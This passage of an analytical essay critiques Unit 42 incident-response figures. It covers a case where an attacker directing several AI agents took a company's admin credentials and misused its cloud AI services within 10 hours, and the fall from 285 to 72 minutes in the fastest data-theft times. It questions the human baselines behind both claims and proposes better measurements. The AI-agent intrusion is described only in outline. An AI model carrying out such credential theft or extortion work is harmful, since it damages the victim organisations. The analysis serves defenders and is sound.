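| --- | --- | --- |
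| Fourteen days by the clock | 336 hours | 34 |
| Ten eight-hour days for one person | 80 hours | 8 |
| Ten eight-hour days for two teams of four | 640 person-hours | 64 |

The team size in the last row is invented, and the row assumes that one attacker worked throughout the 10 hours. The same phrase can support ratios from 8 to 64, even if two weeks is a good estimate. A red team's two weeks might also include planning, avoiding damage and writing a report for the client. The attacker's agents wrote an 80-page report too, but nobody outside the case can tell whether it would satisfy a client.

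The timing data for the AI side are also incomplete. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, a German check of the Unit 42 report, that the report gives no times for individual steps. A diagram in the report shows a person setting goals, judging which routes worked and resuming blocked tasks. The report doesn't give that person's working hours or the time spent preparing the agents for this victim.

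The first published version described the attack as ransomware, which normally involves encrypting the victim's files. Cruz and colleagues corrected this to a ransom attack a day later. A human baseline for a ransomware attack would include time for encryption, which the attacker apparently never did.

The investigators found calls to several AI agents in parallel and scripts that they judged, with high confidence, to be AI-generated. Cornelißen therefore goes too far in arguing that the evidence for AI use comes only from what the attacker said during ransom negotiations. The attacker's statement is the source for the claim about frontier models and special attack software.

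The report supports the claim that an attacker directing AI agents seized a company's main administrative credentials and misused its cloud AI services in under 10 hours. A security team can use that figure to plan its response without knowing how long people would have taken. The two-week figure for human attackers should appear only as Unit 42's unexplained estimate. To replace it with a measurement, Unit 42 could time red teams on a copy of the network or publish its records of jobs with a similar scope. It would need several AI cases and several human ones, because an unusually fast AI attack is more likely to get its own report than one of ordinary speed.

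### From 285 minutes to 72

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, published in February 2026, draws on more than 750 major incidents. According to the company's summary, attackers in the fastest cases took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft, four times as fast as a year earlier. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* adds that the 72-minute figure covers the fastest 25% of intrusions, that the comparable figure a year earlier was 285 minutes, and that the incidents date from October 2024 to September 2025.

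Some of the coverage omitted that detail. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* presents 72 minutes as the time attackers needed in general. The headline also gets the event wrong, because the 72 minutes begin when the attacker is already inside.

The fall from 285 to 72 minutes could have happened without any attacker getting faster. According to SC Media, Unit 42 had earlier found that attackers stole data in less than an hour in 20% of cases. If that figure and the 285 minutes describe the same year, only about 5% of cases took between one hour and 285 minutes. If the share of cases under an hour then rose from 20% to 25%, a change of only 38 cases among 750, the cutoff for the fastest quarter would drop from 285 minutes to about 60.

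There are good reasons to think the mix changed. According to the company's summary, extortion by encryption fell by 15% as more attackers went straight to stealing data. An attacker who doesn't prepare to encrypt may reach the data sooner, with or without AI. The cases also come from organisations that hired Unit 42, which differ from year to year. Average times had already fallen sharply between 2021 and 2024.

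Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), the press release for the report, nevertheless links the fourfold change to attackers' use of AI. It doesn't give separate times for attacks with and without AI, so the 285-minute figure is not a human baseline. Some attackers in the earlier year may have used AI, while some in the later year probably did not.

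The fastest quarter of the intrusions that Unit 42 investigated reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. A company that needs three hours to respond to an alert has reason to worry about that change, whether or not AI caused it.

To estimate AI's contribution, Unit 42 could group the cases by type of attacker, method of entry and type of victim, then weight the later cases so that each group had the same share as in the earlier year. If the fastest quarter of cases still took about 72 minutes, a change in the mix of groups would not explain the fall. Within each group, Unit 42 could also compare intrusions that showed clear traces of AI with those that did not, although skilled attackers may be both faster and better at hiding such traces.
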